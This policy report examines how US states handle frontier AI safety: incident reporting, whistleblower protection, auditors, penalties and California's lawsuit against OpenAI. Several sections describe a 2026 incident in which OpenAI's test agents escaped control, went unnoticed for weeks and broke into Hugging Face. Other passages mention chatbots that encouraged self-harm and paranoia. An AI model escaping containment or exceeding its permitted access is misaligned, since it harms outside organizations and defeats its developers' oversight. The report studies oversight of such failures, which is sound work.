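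Confidentiality can keep attackers from learning about a security flaw before the developer fixes it, and developers may write more frankly if competitors and reporters cannot read their reports. But publicity is also useful. OpenAI's announcement may have prompted Anthropic and Meta to check their own records, and both disclosed similar breakouts within days. A confidential report to one state would have had no such effect unless officials passed on a warning. An office can get some of both benefits by quickly sending other developers a short description of the failure, without the company's name or any details an attacker could use.

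Local governments can prepare too, mostly through ordinary record-keeping. A city that keeps its web submissions and access logs for at least six months can still find a false tip when a developer calls about it two months later. Publishing an address for security reports also helps keep the developer's message out of a general inbox.

### Containing the harm

The developer usually has to contain an incident itself. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, staff can stop it, remove its internet access, or cancel the passwords it has obtained. The affected organization has to secure its own network and check for anything the model left behind. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, no one can recall every copy, so the incident has to be contained at the places at risk.

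None of the three incident-reporting sections gives the receiving office power to order a developer to shut down a model, although California is considering shutdown powers. For now, the office's job is to ask what the developer has done, decide whether the answer is plausible, and bring in other agencies if it is not. As emergency managers, Cal OES and its Illinois counterpart already know how to find other beds and equipment when a hospital loses its computers. DIGIT is part of a financial regulator, so New York needs a working arrangement with the state's emergency managers before the first serious incident.

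When a developer says an incident is "fixed", it may mean that it stopped one copy of the model, closed the route the model used to escape, or retrained the model so that it no longer tries to escape. Only retraining changes the model's behavior, and it is the hardest of the three to check. An office without engineers can still ask which of these the developer has done, and whether anyone outside the company has tested the result.

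### Whistleblowers as another source

State offices will learn about most incidents from the company responsible. If a developer decides that an event does not qualify for reporting, or hides it, there may be no evidence of it outside the company. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement therefore depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

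SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

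This channel is broader than the incident definition in one important way, because it covers dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. An OpenAI safety employee who believed the July breakout revealed a catastrophic risk could have had grounds to go to the attorney general, even though the company had no duty to report the breakout.

In other ways the protection is narrow. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, although developers often hire outside specialists to test their models. Engineers on other teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. SB 53 also doesn't protect reports to Cal OES, so a safety employee who wants the law's protection should go to the attorney general instead. Illinois protects reports to its emergency agency and lets employees use the attorney general's existing Workplace Rights Hotline.

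The Illinois act appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employee reports made under Section 30 from public records requests, but Section 30 has nothing to do with employees, and the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. Another exemption might still keep a tip confidential, but an employee deciding whether to come forward would want more certainty. The legislature could correct the section number with a one-line amendment.

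New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on the state's general labor law. That law covers reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, and it protects many independent contractors. A contractor who tests models may therefore have better protection in New York than under California's specialized law.

Handling tips takes different skills from handling company reports. A developer's safety team may have only a dozen members, so a question that reveals one unusual detail can identify the person who supplied it. Officials who call the developer should therefore ask for a broad set of records, including some they do not need.

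### The first annual summary

California's first summary of incident reports is due on January 1, 2027, and another is due every year after that, according to the State of California's *Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its list of required agency reports. Cal OES must send the anonymized summary to the legislature and the governor. CalMatters, a California news site, pointed out before the law took effect that the summary will not identify the models involved.

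California's summary may not mention the Hugging Face incident, because it covers critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the state decided that this was not one. Someone reading this official account of 2026 could therefore not learn about the year's best-known failure. New York's and Illinois's summaries can cover more, because both laws let the office add any information it considers relevant to frontier model safety and recommend changes to the law.

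If the California summary contains few or no incidents, the number will be hard to interpret. Little may have gone wrong, the definition of an incident may have excluded most of what did, or developers may not have reported everything they should have. Before the law, only three of the 13 companies in a Stanford-based study cited by CalMatters regularly reported incidents. Cal OES could help readers tell these explanations apart by publishing how many reports it received, how many came from the public, how many it judged below the threshold, and how long developers took to file.

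Two other California reports are due the same day. The attorney general must summarize what whistleblowers have reported, which may reveal incidents that companies did not disclose. The state's technology department must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which excluded the Hugging Face break-in.

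## Writing rules and guidance that fit together

New York and Illinois saved work by copying California's definition of a critical safety incident, but they also copied the gap that left the Hugging Face break-in unreported. A state with few experts faces this trade-off with almost every technical rule it writes.

### Four sources for a technical standard

The frontier laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, but they leave most of its technical content to the developers. Suppose a state wants to decide how much help a model may give a novice with a dangerous virus before the developer must restrict the model. The state needs a technical standard, which it can get in four ways.

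| Source | Cost to a state with few experts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Write its own standard | Several specialists for a year or more, then regular updates | Developers pass a weak or outdated test |
| Adopt a national or international standard by reference | Some legal work, repeated for new editions | The standard doesn't fit frontier models, or its publisher changes it |
| Copy another state | Very little | The other state's mistakes come with the text |
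| Approve private verifiers | Staff to vet and supervise them | Verifiers go easy on the companies that pay them |

Few states seem ready to write their own rules and guidance. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analyzed the reports that 18 of them had published. The committees wrote more about benefits than risks, which they tended to discuss briefly and in general terms. Most were advising on AI in general, so they had little reason to explain how to test a frontier model. Still, a state without an AI office would probably turn to such a committee first.

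States already adopt an edition of the National Electrical Code as law instead of writing their own wiring rules. The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, revises the code every three years. For AI, the usual candidate for adoption is the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in 2023. Texas's 2025 AI law gives some companies a defense if they follow the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognized framework.

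NIST's framework explains how a company should organize its risk management. It sets no limit on dangerous capabilities, so a state that adopts it still cannot tell whether a model is too dangerous to release. The text can also change for political reasons. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. A state law tied to the latest version would automatically incorporate such edits, and some state constitutions may prohibit a legislature from delegating that much power to an outside body.

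### Learning from other governments or imitating them

Governments copy each other for good and bad reasons. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) tried to distinguish these reasons by studying when the 675 largest American cities adopted three kinds of smoking restriction between 1975 and 2000. A city learns when it adopts a policy because the policy seems to work elsewhere, and imitates when it does so because of who else has the policy.

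Shipan and Volden used event history analysis, which estimates how a city's chance of adopting a policy in a given year depends on its circumstances. They measured learning by the share of the state's population that already lived under a local restriction, reasoning that policies that spread widely are probably succeeding. They measured imitation by whether the nearest larger city had a restriction. Both made adoption more likely, while state laws that preempted local restrictions and fear of losing business to nearby cities made it less likely. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others. Larger cities learned more and imitated less.

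The result suggests that, among states, those with the fewest experts are the most likely to copy a law just because California passed it. The comparison is loose because a neighboring city can see the effects of a smoking ban within months, which may not be true of an AI safety law. Also, the measure of learning counts adoptions, so a popular but useless policy would look like a success.

New York and Illinois had hardly any record of how SB 53 worked in practice to learn from. Governor Hochul signed New York's law before SB 53 had taken effect, and the Illinois legislature passed its bill less than five months after it did. Both states still had a good reason to copy SB 53, since matching definitions make compliance easier.

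States may also copy drafts written by a company or an interest group. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) brings state legislators and businesses together to write model bills for legislators to introduce in their own states. For *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez built two datasets of these bills to test statistically which legislators relied on them. Legislators used them more when they had less time and fewer resources to write their own, especially if they already sympathized with business. He concludes that ALEC in effect provides policy staff to legislators who lack them.

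The study shows only an association, and it covers only one conservative organization. Well-staffed legislatures take outside drafts too. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, was the outside sponsor of California's SB 813. But California's legislature had the staff and time to rewrite the bill repeatedly over eighteen months. A legislature that meets for 45 or 60 days a year would have more trouble doing that.

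### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how the bill changed across versions. The 2025 proposal would have had the attorney general approve private organizations to certify AI models as safe. Certified developers would have had a defense against lawsuits over injuries. A later version reduced that defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. By June 2026 the bill no longer included liability protection and would have created a seven-member state commission to write safety standards.

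The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards for everything from health care to critical infrastructure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the June version, suggested adding staff or specialist working groups. Legislators kept the working groups and dropped the commission. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate passed an earlier version by 31 votes to 7 in January and the final version by 39 to 0 in August.

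Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The state has less technical work because applicants propose the tests, but somebody at the agency still has to recognize a bad benchmark.

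A verifier may accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. The company can still hire a more lenient verifier next time. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold mortgage securities also paid for their ratings. SB 813 addresses this partly by having verifiers report changes in their funding each year and by letting the agency plan for suspensions over conflicts of interest.

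SB 813 does not require developers to hire a verifier, but it gives them two reasons to do so. If someone later sues over harm from a model, an audit under a standard identified through the law counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The agency must also try to accept reports that companies have already prepared for similar requirements, so a developer that commissions an audit for Illinois might be able to reuse it in California.

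Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, due by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Auditors must avoid financial interests that could impair their independence, and they may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The agency can remove violators from the registry and refer them to the attorney general. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules.

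AB 1405 regulates auditors without requiring any company to have an audit. According to the Assembly committee, California had not enacted any law requiring one as of July 2026. The registry is also expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) puts the agency's estimate for an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year, compared with the $2.8 million the governor proposed for SB 53. Registration fees can cover some of the cost, but a small state that expects private verifiers to save it money should first work out who will supervise them.

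The dates also fit badly with Illinois's law, which requires large developers to begin commissioning audits in 2028, a year before California's registry has to open. Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, while business groups told California legislators that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent". Those groups have an interest in delaying audits, but the Assembly committee also saw the lack of rules about who may conduct audits, and how, as the main obstacle to requiring them.

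A state with few experts could require by law that auditors hold a California designation. This would cost very little and would give auditors one set of qualifications to meet. But if California later loosened its criteria, the other state would get weaker audits without having voted for them. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, expects California's audit laws to preview what other states will do next year.

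### Law and proposals in California

California's November 2026 recommendations go much further than its current laws, and none of them had become law by early December.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Published safety frameworks and incident reports (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 |
| Designation of independent verifiers (SB 813) | Law; criteria due by January 1, 2028 |
| Registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) | Law; registry due by January 1, 2029 |
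| Baseline safety standards set by the state | Proposed |
| Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment | Proposed |
| State power to order an emergency shutdown | Proposed |
| State power to cap the use of AI to build its successors | Proposed |

The recommendations came from an executive order that Newsom signed in September. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. Newsom leaves office in January, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

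The proposals would make SB 813's voluntary checks compulsory. They would also reopen the question of who writes the standards, which legislators avoided in August when they dropped the commission. Verifiers can choose their own benchmarks when their reports are optional evidence, but if a developer needs a verifier's approval to continue training a model, the state has to explain what the verifier is testing for, and a court will expect that explanation too.

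The limit on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds more powerful AI, would be especially hard to draft. The Governor of California describes a power to cap it, while Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Newsroom America, describes a ban. The governor's announcement defines the danger as a model that can design its own successor "without human input". If a statute used those words, a developer could avoid it by having one engineer approve each step. A statute covering any use of AI in developing a model would apply even to an engineer who asked a chatbot to fix a line of code. A workable rule would need a measure between these two, such as the share of the research a model completes without review.

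An emergency shutdown needs a clear trigger. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a power over AI systems that state officials "deem dangerous". Hospitals and other businesses may depend on a model that the state orders shut down, so a mistaken order could do serious harm. The legislature could limit this risk by requiring specific evidence, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, and by giving the developer a hearing within a few days of the order.

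### Conflict, duplication and gaps

Critics of state AI laws use the word "patchwork" for three different problems. Rules conflict when a company cannot obey one without breaking another. They duplicate each other when a company has to do similar work several times. They leave a gap when no rule covers a problem. A single national rule could fix all three, but a law that only blocked state rules would widen the gaps.

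State data breach laws, which began with California's in 2002, have caused all three. Massachusetts bars companies from describing the nature of a breach in the letters they send its residents, while California requires them to explain what happened. No single letter can satisfy both, so companies send different letters to different states, which is a nuisance but not very expensive.

Duplicate state laws on data breaches raise companies' costs. States define personal information differently, set different deadlines and require notices to different officials, so lawyers usually check dozens of statutes after a nationwide breach. Many companies simplify this by following the strictest deadline everywhere.

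The worst gap appeared in 2005, after ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, had given records on about 145,000 people to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. It first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because only California required it to. Attorneys general in other states demanded notice for their residents too, and ChoicePoint agreed. Many legislatures then began copying California's law, but the last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, did not act until 2018.

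The laws seem to have helped somewhat. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared reports of identity theft before and after each state's law took effect, and estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent on average. They could estimate this because states had acted at different times, which would not have happened under a single national law.

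So far, the frontier AI laws mostly create duplication and gaps. A developer has to file similar incident reports with different deadlines, but it can file them all without breaking any law. Most states have no frontier law, and none of the existing ones clearly covers a serious near miss. Conflict would become a bigger problem if states began to regulate what a model can do, because training a separate model for Massachusetts is much harder than printing a separate letter for it.

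### How far the frontier laws agree

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research organization CSIS, compares nine approaches to frontier AI to test the charge that state laws form a patchwork. Six are state bills, including the three that became law in California, New York and Illinois. The others are the European Union's code of practice, commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. The analysis covers developments up to June 2026.

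All nine share four measures. Developers write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks, and take steps to reduce those risks. A developer that does this properly for one state has done most of the work needed for the others.

The agreement is weaker evidence that these measures are right. CSIS says the agreement arose because the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in each process. For example, Rishi Bommasani worked on both the EU code and the California report that Newsom requested. CSIS describes the shared measures as the minimum that all sides would accept and notes that the bills with the heaviest requirements failed. CSIS also chose state bills that already had a similar structure, so its comparison was likely to find similarities.

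The differences are mostly about scope. Illinois requires outside audits, while California and New York dropped that requirement before their bills became law. US states count mass casualties or very large financial losses as catastrophic risks. The EU also covers violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. Its strictest duties begin at a tenth of the computing power threshold in the three state laws. These differences create extra work for developers, but a company can comply with all the laws by following the strictest rule on each point.

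Agreement between states can also be temporary. CSIS reported that mandatory shutdown provisions had lost support since California's failed 2024 bill, but five months after that report, California proposed one again. If its legislature passes the November recommendations, New York and Illinois will have to decide whether to copy California again or keep lighter laws.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

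Insurance regulators have coordinated their guidance on AI without new federal or state laws. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. By 2025 about half the states had issued it, mostly with few changes. New York and Colorado had written their own, more detailed rules.

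The bulletin states that existing laws against unfair discrimination and unfair practices apply to decisions insurers make with AI. It says each insurer should have a written program for managing AI, including systems it buys from vendors. It also lists the documents a regulator may request during an investigation. For a small insurance department, that list may be the most useful part, because an examiner who has never worked with AI can start from it.

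The bulletin explains the law instead of changing it, which limits what it can do but lets a commissioner issue it without waiting for the legislature. Insurers take it seriously mainly because commissioners also license and examine them. State AI offices have no such power over frontier developers, and most states have no AI office.

The approach would still work for incident reporting. Without changing their statutes, California, New York and Illinois could agree on one form that includes the extra questions their staff need to sort urgent reports. A fourth state could adopt the form on its first day.

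### Where compliance-cost estimates come from

Opponents of state AI laws often cite very large cost estimates, most of which are for other kinds of law. A consulting group working for California's Department of Justice estimated in 2019 that companies would spend up to $55 billion on initial compliance with the state's consumer privacy law. The group assigned each company a cost based on its size, from $50,000 for the smallest to $2 million for the largest, and multiplied by the number of companies. The total therefore depends heavily on how many companies the law covers, and a frontier AI law covers a handful.

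The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives money from technology companies, estimated in 2022 that a patchwork of state privacy laws could cost more than $1 trillion over ten years. The estimate depends on all fifty states passing such laws, and many still have not.

In 2021 the foundation's Center for Data Innovation estimated that the EU's AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. It took a compliance cost of 17 percent from a study for the European Commission and applied it to all AI investment. Researchers who worked on that study replied that the figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies without existing quality controls. The Commission had proposed the law and paid for the original study, so it had an interest in a low number. But the disagreement was about a specific assumption, which readers could check regardless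 of who funded the research.

As a rough upper estimate, a developer might hire ten people to comply with all three state frontier laws, at $400,000 each including benefits. That comes to $4 million a year, or 0.8 percent of revenue for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover. Audits and better security would add to this. The cost of fragmentation is only the part that one national law would save, perhaps two or three of the ten salaries. Smaller companies that train frontier models have fewer duties, but each duty would cost them a larger share of their revenue.

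### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between states. Courts have long inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has passed no law, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that several state AI laws could violate this rule. They write for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if those companies faced fewer state rules.

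Perault and Ramaswamy rely mainly on a test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a court can strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They say that much of the burden of a state AI law falls on developers in other states, while paperwork may do little to make residents safer. They also argue that small developers can't avoid this burden, because a developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot keep it out of New York, and a company that offers its model free cannot recover the cost by raising its price.

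The main reply comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 5–4. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it has large effects elsewhere. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in many states must normally obey each state's laws.

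*Ross* is less decisive than it appears. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test, and five thought the pork producers had plausibly claimed a substantial burden. The producers lost because Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of those five, believed judges cannot weigh economic costs against moral benefits. The four dissenters would only have let the case continue, although Perault and Ramaswamy write that they would have struck down the law. An AI safety law would protect lives and property, and courts may find those benefits easier to compare with economic costs.

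The frontier laws should be easier to defend than the pork ban because they mainly require developers to publish documents and file reports, whereas pork producers had to rebuild barns. Perault and Ramaswamy were also writing about an earlier version of New York's law that could have stopped a developer from releasing a model. The final version's strictest duties apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, so most of the startups they want to protect are exempt. Their point about downloadable models still holds for any developer large enough to be covered.

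A federal appeals court gave them some support in 2025, when it struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because the law controlled sales that took place entirely in other states. A state should therefore tie the duties it imposes to models developed or used within its borders, as New York does. Congress could also settle the matter by expressly allowing states to regulate frontier AI, as it did for insurance in 1945.

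California's proposed shutdown power would be harder to defend on these grounds than its current laws, because an order could cut off users in all fifty states. California could argue that several of the developers are headquartered there, so it would be regulating conduct within its own borders. Wyoming could not make that argument if it passed the same law and ordered a company in San Francisco to turn off its model nationwide.

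## Investigating and penalizing developers

After the Hugging Face break-in, California had no power to order OpenAI to shut anything down, but its attorney general could investigate and sue. An enforcement case usually starts with a complaint or a news report. The attorney general's office demands information, analyzes it, chooses a legal ground, and sues or settles. If it wins an order or a promise, it has to check that the company complies. A shortage of technical staff can stop a case at any of these steps.

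### From the break-in to the subpoena

OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, 2026. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told the company to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). An attorney general's office can send such a letter without having engineers on staff. Companies routinely delete old logs, and a company that keeps deleting them after a warning risks penalties in court.

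Technical details are easy to get wrong even at this stage. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes an experimental model as "released" when OpenAI was testing it internally. The error does little harm in a press release, but OpenAI could easily deny the allegation if it appeared in a lawsuit.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. He served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information, on September 30 and announced it the next day. Engineers are most useful to investigators in deciding what to request. A request for "all documents about the incident" may produce thousands of emails and few answers. An engineer who has run tests of AI agents would ask for the agents' activity logs, the network settings of the test environment, and every alert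 from the monitoring system, with the name of the person who saw it.

OpenAI's answers did not satisfy the state. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says they consisted of publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

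A state office often cannot tell what a company has left out of its disclosures, but in this case California had two numbers to compare. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### Testing the developer's account

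The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, and for weeks missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days into the episode.

To prove negligence of this kind, the state has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. That requires expert witnesses, but OpenAI's engineers know the system better than any outsider. Many of the experts a state could hire have worked for OpenAI or a competitor, and OpenAI's lawyers would question them about those jobs.

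The state can also get evidence from people outside the company. In Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, two sources stand out:

- OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organizations about its models' misbehavior by September 30. Those organizations may have logs that OpenAI does not control.
- Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, took part in reviews of the incident. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and one of them had been its contact for both groups.

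A state without experts is most likely to fail when it investigates a developer. The developer offers a plausible explanation, nobody in the state's office can tell whether it is right, and the office accepts a promise to do better or closes the file.

### The legal grounds for California's suit

Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, but not SB 53.

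| Legal ground | What the state has to show | What it can win |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, restitution and a court order |
| Public nuisance | A substantial and unreasonable interference with a right the public shares | An order to end the nuisance |
| SB 53 (not cited) | A failure to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the developer's own framework, or a false statement about risk | Up to $1 million per violation |

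The state had already said that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho reported, so a claim that OpenAI failed to report it would have been weak. SB 53 could still enter the case through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, but the state would have to show that those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 makes binding.

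The deception claim suits a state's lawyers best because they can compare OpenAI's public statements with its records. The complaint alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of experimental tests. The argument would be familiar to a lawyer who has sued a car dealer over false advertising. Every state has a law against deceptive business practices, so even a state with no frontier AI law could bring a similar claim.

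Public nuisance is a less certain legal basis. Bonta argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. OpenAI could answer that the known harm fell on particular organizations, which can sue for themselves. Hugging Face found that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. California has won a large nuisance case against makers of lead paint, but it took from 2000, when local governments first sued, until 2019, when the companies settled for $305 million.

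In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also listed steps taken since July, including stronger safeguards and detailed technical reports. The point about other labs may help OpenAI argue that its conduct was normal for the industry, but it also helps the state, because a problem that every lab knows about is foreseeable.

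In early December the case was still at its opening stage, and no court had ruled on any of the claims. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### The Midas Project's allegation

In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model in four categories of risk, including loss of control, and to assign the model a tier from one to three in each.

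*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra. The company published evaluations under an older internal document, the Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI says that it is confident it complies, and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices line up with legal requirements.

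A state could settle much of this without testing a model. It would need to work through four questions:

1. **Did OpenAI assess loss of control for each release?** Internal records would show this, and a subpoena can get them.
2. **Did it assign tiers?** If it did no assessment or assigned no tiers, it probably failed to follow its own framework.
3. **Did it have to publish the results?** SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments it does under its framework when it releases a new frontier model. Lawyers would have to decide whether the missing assessments fall within that duty.
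4. **Can the older evaluations stand in for the new ones?** Here the office needs someone who understands both sets of tests.

The allegation is therefore a better first case for a small office than the break-in, but it concerns only paperwork. A developer could assign a tier to every model and get them all wrong, and only an office with model testers would find out. A strict ruling might also lead developers to promise less in their frameworks, although SB 53 requires them to publish and justify any material change.

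The Midas Project had made a separate allegation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) says the case could become the first test of SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so a watchdog that finds a violation cannot sue, even if the state's lawyers are too busy to take the case.

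### Penalties compared with revenue

New York's legislature first passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, much larger than the penalties in California's SB 53. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the fines. Governor Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to SB 53. The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of two developers, one at the $500 million threshold for the strictest duties and one at $20 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $20 billion in 2025.

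| Law or proposal | Maximum penalty | Share of $500 million | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| New York, as amended | $1 million for a first violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| | $3 million for later ones | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| Illinois | Not researched | – | – |
| New York, as first passed | $10 million for a first violation | 2% | 0.05% |
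| | $30 million for later ones | 6% | 0.15% |
| June House draft | $1 million per day, here for 30 days | 6% | 0.15% |

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. By comparison, the European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, 3 percent would be $600 million.

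Whether a penalty deters developers also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer can save $2 million by skipping a safety assessment, and the state would catch it one time in five. The fine would have to exceed $10 million to make skipping the assessment unprofitable. If the state could catch every violation, a fine of just over $2 million would be enough. States with few experts therefore need larger penalties to deter developers equally well, but the penalties in all of these states are currently small. Bad publicity and court orders can also deter developers.

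How a court counts violations can affect the total penalty more than the amount set for each one. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the two OpenAI defendants would owe at most $400,000 between them. Counting misleading statements instead could produce a much larger sum. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 per violation but counted brochures and other communications separately.

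Bonta is also asking the court to take away any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits could exceed the penalties, but the state would have to work out how much OpenAI earned from testing models unsafely.

### New York's unit and the suits over ChatGPT

New York's attorney general announced an AI unit in November, weeks before the RAISE Act's duties begin. Compliance Week's *New York AG launches AI enforcement unit* (2026) describes the unit's purpose as protecting residents' safety and privacy from AI harms, which is broader than enforcing one law on frontier models. A permanent unit can apply what its staff learn in one case to the next. It will depend on DIGIT for incident reports, but DIGIT only has to consider passing them on. The two offices should agree before January on which reports the unit will always receive.

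States without a frontier AI law have also sued. Florida was the first, suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. Its complaint includes claims under the state's deceptive practices law and others such as negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and it seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). On October 14, eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe even though it gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and harmed children. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them.

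These suits require less work from technical staff than a case about an escaped model would. A jury can read a conversation in which a chatbot encouraged a teenager to hurt himself, and the state can call his parents and doctors as witnesses. The state still needs internal records and some expert help to prove that OpenAI knew of the danger and could have prevented it. The suits also suggest that states will probably assign their lawyers to products residents use every day, because residents complain about those products and few will ever complain about a badly isolated test environment.

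### How states pooled their lawyers against tobacco and opioid companies

Despite its poverty, Mississippi was the first state to sue the tobacco industry to recover the cost of treating smokers. Its attorney general, Mike Moore, filed the case in 1994 with private law firms that paid the expenses in return for a share of any winnings. Other states followed, and in 1998 the largest tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately.

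A small state gained lawyers, documents and experts that it could not have paid for, but it lost most of its control over the outcome. Eight attorneys general negotiated the 1998 agreement, and the others had less than a week to accept it. States that signed gave up most future claims against the tobacco companies. Arbitrators awarded about $8 billion to the private lawyers who had represented Mississippi, Florida and Texas, which the companies paid.

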